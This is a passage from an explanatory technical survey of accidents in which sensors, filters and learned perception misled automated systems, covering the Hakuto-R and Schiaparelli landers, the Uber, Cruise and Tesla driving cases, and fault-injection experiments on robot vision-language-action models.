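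Tolker-Nielsen reports that the software otherwise did what its specification required. Investigators found an error in the sign of the rotation rate, but tests after the accident showed that it made no difference, because a false rotation in either direction would have produced an equally large error. Because the control rules were written down, investigators could distinguish this harmless mistake from the one that caused the crash.

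### Hakuto-R

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R craft in a crater on the Moon in April 2023, but the craft crashed. As it crossed the crater's rim, it passed over a cliff about 3 km high, so its altitude reading rose sharply. ispace (2023) concluded that the way the software handled this change most likely caused the crash.

The software compared the reading with the altitude expected at that point, and the difference was larger than its designers had allowed for. According to the company's account, quoted by Digital Trends, the software attributed the difference to a faulty sensor and blocked its later readings. It then relied on an estimate based on the expected altitude. That estimate reached zero when the craft was still about 5 km above the surface. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129* says the craft kept descending at less than 1 metre per second until it ran out of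 fuel, then fell. A slow descent would have been appropriate just above the ground.

The safety check gave the lander's software false information. Engadget's *Japan's ispace says Hakuto-R crashed because it got confused by a crater rim* explains that the company had added the filter to protect the lander from a hardware fault in the sensor, but the sensor was working. An investigator who tested only the sensor would have found nothing wrong. Finding the fault requires comparing the sensor's output with the value that reached the navigation rules after filtering.

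The evidence is more limited than for the other accidents because it comes mainly from the company's own analysis of its flight data. The analysis found that after the company changed the landing site in February 2021, its simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route, according to a statement quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error*.

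### Which reading should a check reject?

A plausibility check compares a reading with another reading or with an expected value. A mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. In an invented example, a sensor fault produces an apparent 3 km jump in altitude in one landing in 1,000, while a cliff that planners left out of the expected altitudes produces the same jump in one landing in 100. A rule that rejects the sensor after every such jump would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Designers therefore need to estimate how often their expectations will be wrong as well as how often the sensor will fail.

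Designers also need to decide how long a system should reject a sensor's data. The A330 accepted new values after 1.2 seconds without comparing all three units, which let the spike through. Hakuto-R rejected its sensor's data permanently, so no later reading could correct the mistake. After the Qantas accident, Airbus chose to reject a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle-of-attack values oscillated suspiciously. This would not have helped Hakuto-R, because an A330 that loses one unit has two others, while the lander had only a calculation that did not account for the cliff. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, from an earlier inquiry into a rocket failure, takes the opposite approach and advises that no sensor should stop sending its best available data.

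Schiaparelli could have used simpler checks. Tolker-Nielsen recommends that software reject a negative altitude, or a change from 3.7 km to below ground in one second. These checks do not require a second sensor, because the values are physically impossible. After detecting the error, the lander would still have needed another way to descend, and the inquiry suggested that it could have used the radar to recover part of its orientation.

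### What would have stopped each accident

No investigator tried every possible remedy, so some entries in this table are inferences from how the systems worked.

| Case | Another sensor | Limit on commands | Better check | More realistic testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Yes, if MCAS had used both sensors | Probably | Compare the two sensors | Could have exposed the repeated commands |
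| Qantas 72 | No, it already had three units | Existing limits reduced the harm | Compare all units when the hold ends | Only if it included spikes 1.2 seconds apart |
| Schiaparelli | Not one with the same measurement limit | Unlikely | Reject impossible altitudes | Simulate the parachute's motion and a saturated sensor |
| Hakuto-R | Possibly, if the filter accepted its agreement | Unlikely | Allow the sensor back into use | Include the terrain on the actual route |

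A second sensor helps only if the software uses it and the same event does not disable both. Boeing's revised software uses both angle-of-attack sensors. If they disagree, the software cannot determine which is right, but it can withhold the nose-down command because the aircraft can fly without it. On Schiaparelli, a second motion sensor of the same type would probably have reached its limit during the same swing.

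Limits on command authority restrict how far software can move a control, regardless of its sensor readings. Boeing's revised MCAS can activate only once for each high angle-of-attack event, and it must leave the pilots enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. The A330 already had such limits. At the time of the accident, its two protections could move the elevator by about 10° in total. One required a high reading for two seconds when the aircraft was close to the ground, and the other did not operate at low speed. The ATSB concluded that the flaw was very unlikely to have caused the loss of an aircraft.

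In both the 737 MAX and the A330, a false high angle led software to push the nose down, but only the 737 MAX crashes killed people. This is not a controlled comparison, because the A330's false readings were brief and it was flying at 37,000 feet. Still, a limit on the software's authority can take effect before anyone identifies the false reading. Such a limit works best when a weaker command is safe, which is not always true for a lander. Schiaparelli crashed because its software turned off the engines it needed to land, and Hakuto-R ran out of fuel even though its commands were gentle.

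Testing would have helped most with the two landers, although more simulations alone would not have been enough. Schiaparelli's simulations left out changes in the parachute's area as it opened, and those changes alone could explain the fast rotation. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a more detailed model, many runs exceeded the sensor's limit. The original test bench also could not feed motion to the sensor during tests of the complete control loop, and nobody tested how the delivered sensor behaved at its limit. The earlier rocket inquiry had recommended this kind of test, with realistic input and as much real equipment as possible.

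The A330's flaw would have been harder to find through testing. The ATSB thought testers would not realistically have tried spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless they already suspected a problem. It suggested systematically examining how the filter handled different inputs in each mode, especially when it switched between modes. That would probably have revealed the flaw, but it would be difficult to examine an entire flight-control system this way.

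### Missing rates and near misses

Accident reports rarely show how common a failure is. The Qantas investigation had unusually good data, with one such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The ATSB considered this rate acceptable under certification rules, which allowed at most about one failure of this severity in 10 million hours. But an estimate based on one event is imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one event in a billion hours to two in 10 million hours, so the true rate could have been above the limit. The landers provide even less information about rates, because each made a single attempt.

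Reports start from accidents, so they provide little evidence of how often a filter prevents one. Airbus knew that isolated spikes could occur on many flights, and its filter blocked almost all of the spikes on Flight 72. To decide whether a filter improves safety, engineers would need to compare the false readings it stops with the true ones it rejects. The reports also don't measure how much each cause contributed. Molloy counts nine contributing factors in the Lion Air investigation, and *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, says it is not intended to imply blame or liability.

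Some failures leave almost no record. The unit that sent the false values on Flight 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft on 12 September 2006. Stall warnings and other alerts continued for 30 minutes, until the crew switched off part of the unit, but the failure did not affect the aircraft's path. Maintenance tests found no fault, and the aircraft returned to service. Investigators who looked into the event after the 2008 accident had no flight data from it. The ATSB found that manufacturers often lack information about such problems unless an airline removes the equipment for examination.

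The Lion Air aircraft also had similar control problems on the flight before its accident, according to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*. The crew filed an incomplete report after that flight, and nobody fixed the fault. Investigators examined both earlier flights because the same aircraft later had an accident. Similar faults on aircraft that never had an accident may not appear in any investigation.

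## Investigations of cars that perceive with learned models

After the aircraft and lander accidents, investigators could read the control rule and the number that went into it. They can read less of how a car makes decisions when it recognises objects with machine learning. The perception software may misinterpret good sensor data, and written rules may then make the error worse. Investigators also have to judge the people who were supposed to be supervising.

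### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one employee at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later.

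| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
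| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and two design choices turned that error into a wrong prediction. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also predicted paths partly from how each type of object usually moves, expecting a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane and an unknown object to stay where it was. It did not expect any type of object to cross the road away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators occasionally met people doing so.

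The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held back its braking for one second, without alerting the operator, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After that second, it could brake up to those limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

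By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, even without the one-second delay, braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, because the deceleration would have built up so slowly. Uber later raised the limit on that build-up to 20 m/s³, which would have brought the impact speed down to the low 20s.

The sensors had collected enough information to avoid the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the car reported no sensor failures on the trip. Uber also ran software from September 2018 on the recorded sensor data, and it classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This reverses a restoration test by changing the software and keeping the inputs the same. The evidence has weaknesses because Uber ran the test itself, the developers already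 knew which situation the earlier software had failed to handle, and they had changed several things at once, so the test can't show which change mattered most.

The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to rank conflicting commands. Uber fixed this integration fault after the crash by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority. Volvo simulated how its braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. It avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

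Uber relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking toward the bottom of the centre console. Uber had recently cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos that showed how closely they watched the road. The NTSB attributed her prolonged distraction partly to this lack of oversight. An attentive operator might well have prevented the crash, but she would have had to notice the danger herself, because the software's only warning came too late.

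### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Yang and colleagues cite this crash as an example of a planner acting on a misclassified situation.

A report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel appeared in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. The taxi's rules required it to move out of traffic after a side impact. If the software had classified the impact correctly, the taxi would have stayed where it was.

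The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to one of the side cameras, but the software did not classify or track them as part of a person, so a blind sensor doesn't explain the error. The software in Tempe had kept detecting an object until the crash, whereas this software moved the taxi without correctly determining where the woman it had just been tracking had gone. There was also nobody in the taxi to look underneath it.

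### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's cars can detect when they cannot see properly. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. The agency's first set of questions, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), concerned how well FSD performed in such conditions. The inquiry has since focused on whether FSD recognises poor visibility and warns the driver in time.

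On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last stage of an investigation, and Transport Topics reports that it could lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person who died was a pedestrian. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

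Degradation detection is a system's ability to detect that its own sensing has become unreliable. In fog, a working camera accurately records the fog, but the image contains little information about the road. Perception software may then find no car ahead, which is much weaker evidence of an empty road than the same result on a clear day. A degradation detector would correct the rate at which the software is assumed to miss cars, or at least prompt a driver to take over.

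In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings are preliminary, and NHTSA still calls the problem an "alleged defect".

#### Cameras without radar

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced degradation detection during the change. Radar has its own weaknesses, but fog and glare affect it much less than cameras, so the two sensors are less likely to fail together. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that conflicting signals from different types of sensor confuse the system and create more risk than relying on one type, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese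 site Sina.

The Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R landings give Musk's argument some support, because in both cases software detected a conflict and trusted the wrong source. But removing one sensor only removes the sign of a conflict, and the remaining sensor may still be wrong. Uber's car in Tempe had radar, lidar and cameras, and it crashed because of how its software used their data, so that crash doesn't settle the question either. A fair test would replay the Tesla crashes with realistic radar data added, but no such test is public.

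In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for all communications, test records and safety assessments connected with a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

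#### Tesla's update and the missing crashes

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to degradation detection the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, which implies that it would have made no difference to the other six. Any effect on those three could range from a slightly earlier alert to no crash at all. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

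Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" method that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, according to NHTSA's summary of the inquiry's first stage. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether this method would have improved detection in each crash. Even if the method works as Tesla described, it would mainly help with glare, because counting light more precisely can't recover a view that dust has blocked.

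Nine may be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. If Tesla searched its records for crashes in which the car registered poor visibility, it would miss those in which the car failed to register it. NHTSA's definition therefore also includes crashes in which a later assessment or a customer's complaint points to poor visibility.

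The number of crashes doesn't give a crash rate, either. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but drivers may not use FSD equally in all weather. To judge the risk, investigators would need to know how far the cars drove with FSD in fog, dust and glare, and how often human drivers crash in the same conditions.

#### The time between losing sight and taking over

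For each condition in which FSD hands control back, the July letter asks Tesla for a series of time intervals:

- from when the obscured area first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

These intervals matter because a correct warning can come too late even when every part of the system works. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second, or about 67 mph. The system takes two seconds to recognise a bank of fog and one more to alert the driver, who needs two seconds to start braking. The car covers 150 metres in those five seconds and needs another 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², so it would hit a stationary truck 200 metres ahead.

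NHTSA also asks how far away FSD can detect an object, and how far away it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. These distances were very different in Tempe, where radar detected the woman long before impact but the software never classified her correctly. NHTSA also asks Tesla to describe any conditions that FSD cannot recognise. This question may be the hardest to answer from FSD's own records, because a condition the system can't recognise would not trigger an entry. Testers would have to create such conditions deliberately or compare the car's logs with another source, such as a weather station or a person watching the video.

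Any detector of poor visibility also has to balance missed warnings against false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 90% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others would produce about 11 false alarms for every correct one. Drivers might start to ignore the alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more dangerous minutes.

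In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how it has made this trade-off. It requests the detector's thresholds, its counts of correct and incorrect results, and the number of training examples that contained fog, glare or dust. It also asks about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to see any studies of how this affected drivers.

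Unnecessary braking is also a problem. On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The closure suggests that investigators should not treat a false alarm and a missed hazard as equally serious, though it doesn't show that Tesla could make its fog detector more sensitive with few drawbacks.

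#### Tesla's position

Tesla says FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. Drivers can often see fog without an alert. But NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

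Tesla's public statements weaken its case. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 examples of how Tesla and Musk have described the system and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about trouble with fog, rain and sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these statements would have less reason to take over in fog.

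Tesla's answers to the July letter were due by 12 August 2026. NHTSA has not yet published them or a final finding. The investigation still appeared to be open in early December, although the latest account of it is the AI-generated article by 试驾备忘录.

### Separating the layers

The three investigations support different conclusions about where the failures arose. The entries for Tesla are the least certain, because NHTSA has not finished its work and the decision rules are not public.

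| Layer | Uber | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor limits | Minor, since radar and lidar detected the woman early | Minor, since a camera showed her legs | Probably major, since glare, fog and dust obscured the view |
| Learned perception | Classification kept changing | Wrong account of the impact and of where she was | Missed vehicles ahead and failed to recognise poor visibility |
| Written decision rules | Discarded past positions and restricted braking | Pull over after a side impact | Thresholds and alert design, still under investigation |
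| Human supervision | Distracted operator with little oversight | Nobody in the car | Drivers who received late warnings or none |

None of these crashes required a broken component, and road-vehicle safety standards distinguish this kind of failure from a malfunction. The restoration test is harder to apply to such failures. Airbus could remove a false number from the A330's input, but removing fog from a recorded video requires guessing what was behind it. Investigators can instead recreate the scene in clear weather or, if the car has a separate planner, correct the planner's input.

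### Were the objectives sound?

Uber's car would probably have passed a restoration test for this crash, meaning that it would have behaved acceptably if given true information. If its planner had received a stable classification and a correct path several seconds earlier, it could have slowed gently without reaching the emergency rules. Cruise's taxi would probably have passed too, because it would have stayed still if it had received the correct classification of the impact.

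Even with better perception, Uber's emergency rules would have been dangerous in other situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the car classifies her correctly at once but is too close to stop. The software would have waited a second and then slowed gradually, although braking hard could have meant that she was injured rather than killed. The designers had written an objective that gave no weight to making an unavoidable collision less severe, which was a flaw in the objective itself.

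The one-second delay is harder to classify. Uber said it added the delay because its software sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and braking suddenly for no reason can cause a crash. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car, though the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed sudden braking. Waiting for confirmation can be sensible when a system's perception is unreliable, but the length of the wait also depends on how much the designers care about a false stop compared with a late one. As in the fog example, the same behaviour could come from a low estimate of the danger or from little weight given to the collision.

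Cruise's rule also involved a choice of priorities. Moving out of traffic can prevent a second crash, but it is risky if someone may be under the car. A rule that gave more weight to that possibility would have kept the taxi still until the software had established where the pedestrian was, even if it had misread the impact. Tesla has comparable choices about how sensitive to make the detector, how noticeable to make the alert and whether the car should slow down before the driver responds. If Tesla's records show that it accepted more missed warnings to avoid annoying drivers, better cameras would address only part of the problem.

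Such trade-offs can be less severe than designers expect. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, although it had also made other improvements and its cars were driving no faster than 25 mph.

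## Experiments that break a robot's cameras and sensors

Robotics researchers can run the same task twice, once with a working camera and once with a broken one. This is fault injection, in which testers deliberately break a sensor or tool to see how a system behaves. It provides the comparison required for the restoration test. Investigators can't make that comparison after a road crash, because they can't take the fog out of a recorded video to see what the car would have done without it. The main weakness of the robot evidence is that most of the robots are simulated.

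### How images become movements

Most of the robots in these experiments run on vision-language-action models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes their usual design. An image encoder converts the camera pictures into numbers, and a language model combines these with the written instruction and the robot's readings of its own position. An action decoder then produces the motor commands, often as a short sequence that the robot completes before using new camera pictures.

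The robot arms usually have two cameras. A scene camera stands beside the table and shows the whole workspace, while a wrist camera moves with the arm and shows the gripper and whatever is in front of it.

### Two faults that ruin the same task

Suh and colleagues tested two of these models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They either replaced one camera's picture with a black frame or kept repeating the frame from the moment the fault began, while everything else kept working. With working cameras, π0.5 succeeded in 93.1% of 450 episodes and GR00T in 98.7%. Blacking out the wrist camera cut these rates to 13.1% and 12.2%, and freezing it cut them to 3.6% and zero.

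They also measured physical effects in one group of tasks, with 150 episodes per condition. The table gives the results for π0.5 with position readings. An object counts as disturbed if it wasn't the target and the robot moved it more than 2 cm.

| Camera fault | Success, fault from the start | Objects disturbed | Success, fault after the gripper closes | Objects disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
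| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 95.3% | 1.3% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 66.0% | 6.7% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 77.3% | 2.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 42.7% | 69.3% | 5.3% |

Both wrist-camera faults ruin the task if they begin at the start, so success rates alone don't show how differently the robot behaves under each. It disturbed other objects in 42.7% of episodes with a frozen picture and 5.3% with a black one. It also pressed with more than 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kg, for at least five readings in a row in 36.0% of episodes with the frozen picture, but never with the black one. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82.0% of episodes with a frozen wrist camera, compared with 3.3% with a black one.

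Differences in episode length explain little of the gap between the frozen and black pictures. The robot succeeded more often with the black picture, and successful episodes end early, which leaves less time to hit anything. But even if every disturbance with the black picture happened in a failed episode, the robot would have disturbed objects in only 6.8% of those failures. When Suh and colleagues counted only the first 105 steps of each episode, the robot disturbed objects in 23.3% of episodes with a frozen picture and 2.0% with a black one.

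A frozen picture is the worse fault on a crowded table, but a black one can do more harm once the robot is holding something. Without position readings, GR00T dropped its object in 42.7% of episodes when the wrist camera went black after the gripper closed, but in 6.7% when the camera froze. During blackouts, the models switched more often between commands to open and close the gripper. A frozen picture still shows a closed gripper, so it probably doesn't trigger a command to open. With position readings, both drop rates were below 7%, and the difference could be due to chance.

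#### Measuring harm

No measure of harm in these tests is perfect. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) objects to counting every contact with a non-target object as a collision, because a robot may need to touch the table or push something aside. Suh and colleagues' contact measure has this problem, since it can include intentional contact with fixtures. Force measurements are also uncertain. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that scores safety separately from success, warns that the simulator may smooth out brief impacts. Measuring whether a bowl ended up 2 cm from its original place depends less on such details.

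Robots can also do harm while completing a task, which *SafeStage* (2026) calls "unsafe success". *When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026) found this in only 0.5% to 5% of simulated episodes, depending on the condition. Most of the harm happened in episodes where the robot failed the task. A success rate counts every failure equally, whether the arm stopped short of a bowl or swept across the table.

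### Why a frozen picture misleads slowly

Suppose the wrist camera freezes when a bowl is 10 cm ahead of the gripper. The model correctly moves the gripper forward. When the gripper reaches the bowl, the picture still shows a 10 cm gap, so the model keeps moving it forward, which would be reasonable if the picture were current.

The commands that Suh and colleagues recorded, at 20 a second, fit this explanation. They stayed close to normal for the first second after the camera froze, so a tester who watched only that long would see nothing wrong. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the freeze, they no longer matched the normal commands. With a black wrist picture, π0.5 still moved roughly in the normal direction during that period, with a median cosine similarity of 0.74.

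The timing of the fault also matters, because the models rely on different cameras at different stages. Suh and colleagues gave π0.5 a current picture from one camera and a picture from ten frames earlier from the other, then checked which picture its command matched. Early in an episode, the command matched the wrist camera's picture 77% of the time. While the robot was carrying an object, it matched the scene camera's picture 61.5% of the time. This may be why freezing the wrist camera affected the task much less after the gripper closed, while freezing the scene camera still made the task fail.

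### What position readings restore

Position readings show the model where the arm is, but not where the bowl is. Suh and colleagues tested the two kinds of information separately by erasing parts of the simulated camera images. When they erased the robot from the scene camera's images, π0.5 succeeded in 50.7% of episodes with position readings and 13.3% without them. When they erased the objects from the wrist camera's images, it succeeded in 2.7% with or without them, although the scene camera still showed every object.

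The position readings also helped much more with black pictures than with frozen ones. They raised π0.5's success from 12.7% to 23.3% when the scene camera was black, but only from 1.3% to 2.7% when it was frozen. The readings can partly fill the gap left by a black picture, but a frozen picture contradicts them, and the models seem to have relied on the picture. With a frozen wrist camera, the robot disturbed objects slightly more often with the readings (42.7%) than without them (37.3%). Suh and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences like this may reflect chance in training.

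### Moved cameras, noisy readings and late commands

A model can fail because of its camera even when the camera works perfectly. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the position and field of view of the scene camera. The success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and from 76.5% to 1.1% for another model, OpenVLA. The moved camera still sent accurate images, but the models had learned to act from one viewpoint. Moving the camera back would restore good behaviour, although the fault lies at least as much in the models' learned perception as in the camera.

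A wrist camera helped in these tests. One version of OpenVLA still succeeded 59.7% of the time with a wrist camera, but only 16.8% without one. Relying on a wrist camera has a drawback, though, since the models in Suh and colleagues' tests could hardly work without a good wrist view. These figures for moved cameras are also from 2025, and some newer models do better. In Liu and Thapa Magar's test, π0.5 still succeeded in 57% of episodes after the scene camera was rotated 60° around the workspace, though the two tests did not move the camera in the same way.

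*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 faults in vision, language, position readings, actions and surroundings, each at three strengths. Each model's success rate was between 79% and 97% without faults, and averaged between 40% and 63% with them. Covering part of the picture did the most damage, leaving models with about a third of their normal success on average. Errors in the reported position of the gripper came next, leaving them with 39%.

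Models that look equally good on clean inputs can depend on very different input channels. When the testers replaced every position reading with zero, three of the seven models kept 7% or less of their normal success rate. The other four did about as well as they had when the testers replaced only a tenth of the readings with the previous value. Every model did worse the longer its commands were delayed. With a delay of five steps, the models kept between 16% and 45% of their normal success rate, even though their sensor inputs were correct and they computed their actions as usual.

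Such tests don't reliably rank channels by fragility, because the ranking depends on which faults the testers choose and how strong they make them. On average, the models in LIBERO-MOR coped better with action faults than with vision faults. But Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested 17 faults and concluded that actions were the most fragile part, because noise of only 5% of the allowed range made π0 fail completely. None of the 22 faults in LIBERO-MOR freezes a camera, and the benchmark measures only success, so it would miss the difference that Suh and colleagues found.

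LIBERO-MOR also tests one fault at a time, which can hide dangerous combinations of faults. Liu and Thapa Magar ran π0.5 through 4,000 episodes with different camera angles and delays. They counted a safety violation when the robot moved a bystander object more than 2 cm or pressed on something with more than 150 newtons.

| | No delay | 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Original camera angle | 4.5% | 8.0% |
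| Camera rotated by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

Together, the two faults produced violations in 58.5% of episodes, compared with the 25% expected if their effects added up. Liu and Thapa Magar suggest that each fault uses up part of a safety margin, and that harm begins only when the margin is gone. Such delays can occur without a broken part, because π0.5 takes 221 ms to plan its movements on an ordinary consumer graphics card.

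### Repairs that raise success and sometimes contact

One remedy is to train the model on camera failures. Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 after replacing one camera's picture with a black frame in 20% of the training examples. In tests with a black scene camera, the success rate rose from 22% to 94%. The training also helped with frozen frames, which the model had never seen. Success rose from 2.7% to 53.0% when the scene camera froze and from zero to 30.0% when the wrist camera froze.

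The results were worse for a model without position readings. With a frozen wrist camera, the model's success rate stayed at zero after the training, and the share of time the robot spent touching non-target objects rose from 5.9% to 10.0%. However, the training made the robot's joints exceed their speed limits less often.

Suh and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. When a picture was completely black or exactly repeated the previous one, their software replaced the encoder's output with the average output for normal pictures. With a black scene camera, this raised success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of episodes with disturbed objects from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that a black picture makes the robot move less, while the average resembles a real view and makes the robot more likely to act. With a frozen scene camera, the repair improved both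 measures. But when the wrist camera went black around the time of the grasp, the repair cut success from 77% to 51%.

Guo and colleagues train a model to choose the same action when blur, noise or rewording changes an input without changing its meaning. They also train it against the action errors that do the most damage. This training raised π0's average success across their 17 faults by 12.6 percentage points in simulation, and by 30 points on a real arm with four kinds of fault and 100 demonstrations. But training for consistency can't help when a camera freezes, because the picture stays the same while the correct action changes, and the model will keep making the same mistake.

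*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate monitor, which looks for contradictions between the movement visible in the camera images and the robot's position readings and recent commands. When the images are late, the software tries to correct them, which raised π0's success rate from 76.2% to 86.0% in simulation. When the images are frozen, it stops the arm, and it did so in time in every simulated trial. This form of degradation detection uses the evidence that the models in Suh and colleagues' tests largely ignored. A check for repeated frames would also catch a frozen camera, but not a delayed one, because each late frame is new.

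Monitors can also correct the readings of other sensors. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, built one for a simulated four-legged robot. It identified faulty sensors and corrected their readings while the robot walked, raising the number of successful episodes from 259 to 382 out of 640. It raised no false alarms in 64 episodes without faults, but with so few episodes the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%, and a robot that walks all day would need a much lower rate.

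### When the test itself is faulty

Fault-injection software can also fail silently. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, tested a simulated arm that had to pick up a block and put it in a marked zone. Either the language model Llama-3 or a fixed script planned the movements. To simulate a slow sensor, Joy's software was supposed to give the planner information that was 0.56, 1.02 or 1.50 seconds old. But the software had stored only half a second of history when the planner requested the block's position, so all three settings produced the same 0.50-second delay.

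Both planners succeeded in all 15 episodes with the slow sensor. Joy compared the requested delay with the delivered one and reports that they differed. Without that check, the results would have suggested that the robot could tolerate a delay of 1.5 seconds. Even the half-second delay tested very little, because the block fell only 2.5 cm onto the table in that time and the gripper could tolerate an error of about 3.5 cm. A longer delay might not have mattered either, because the block lay still after it landed.

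When Joy didn't corrupt the written plan, each planner succeeded in 33 of 60 episodes, and both failed in the same ones. Joy concludes that physical faults affect a language model and a script equally. This held in the test, but both planners wrote their whole plan at the start, so the language model couldn't respond when the block slipped. The corrupted plans stopped only the language model, because the script didn't send its plan as text. In those episodes, a validity check rejected the plan and the arm didn't move, so the success rate was zero but the arm hit nothing.

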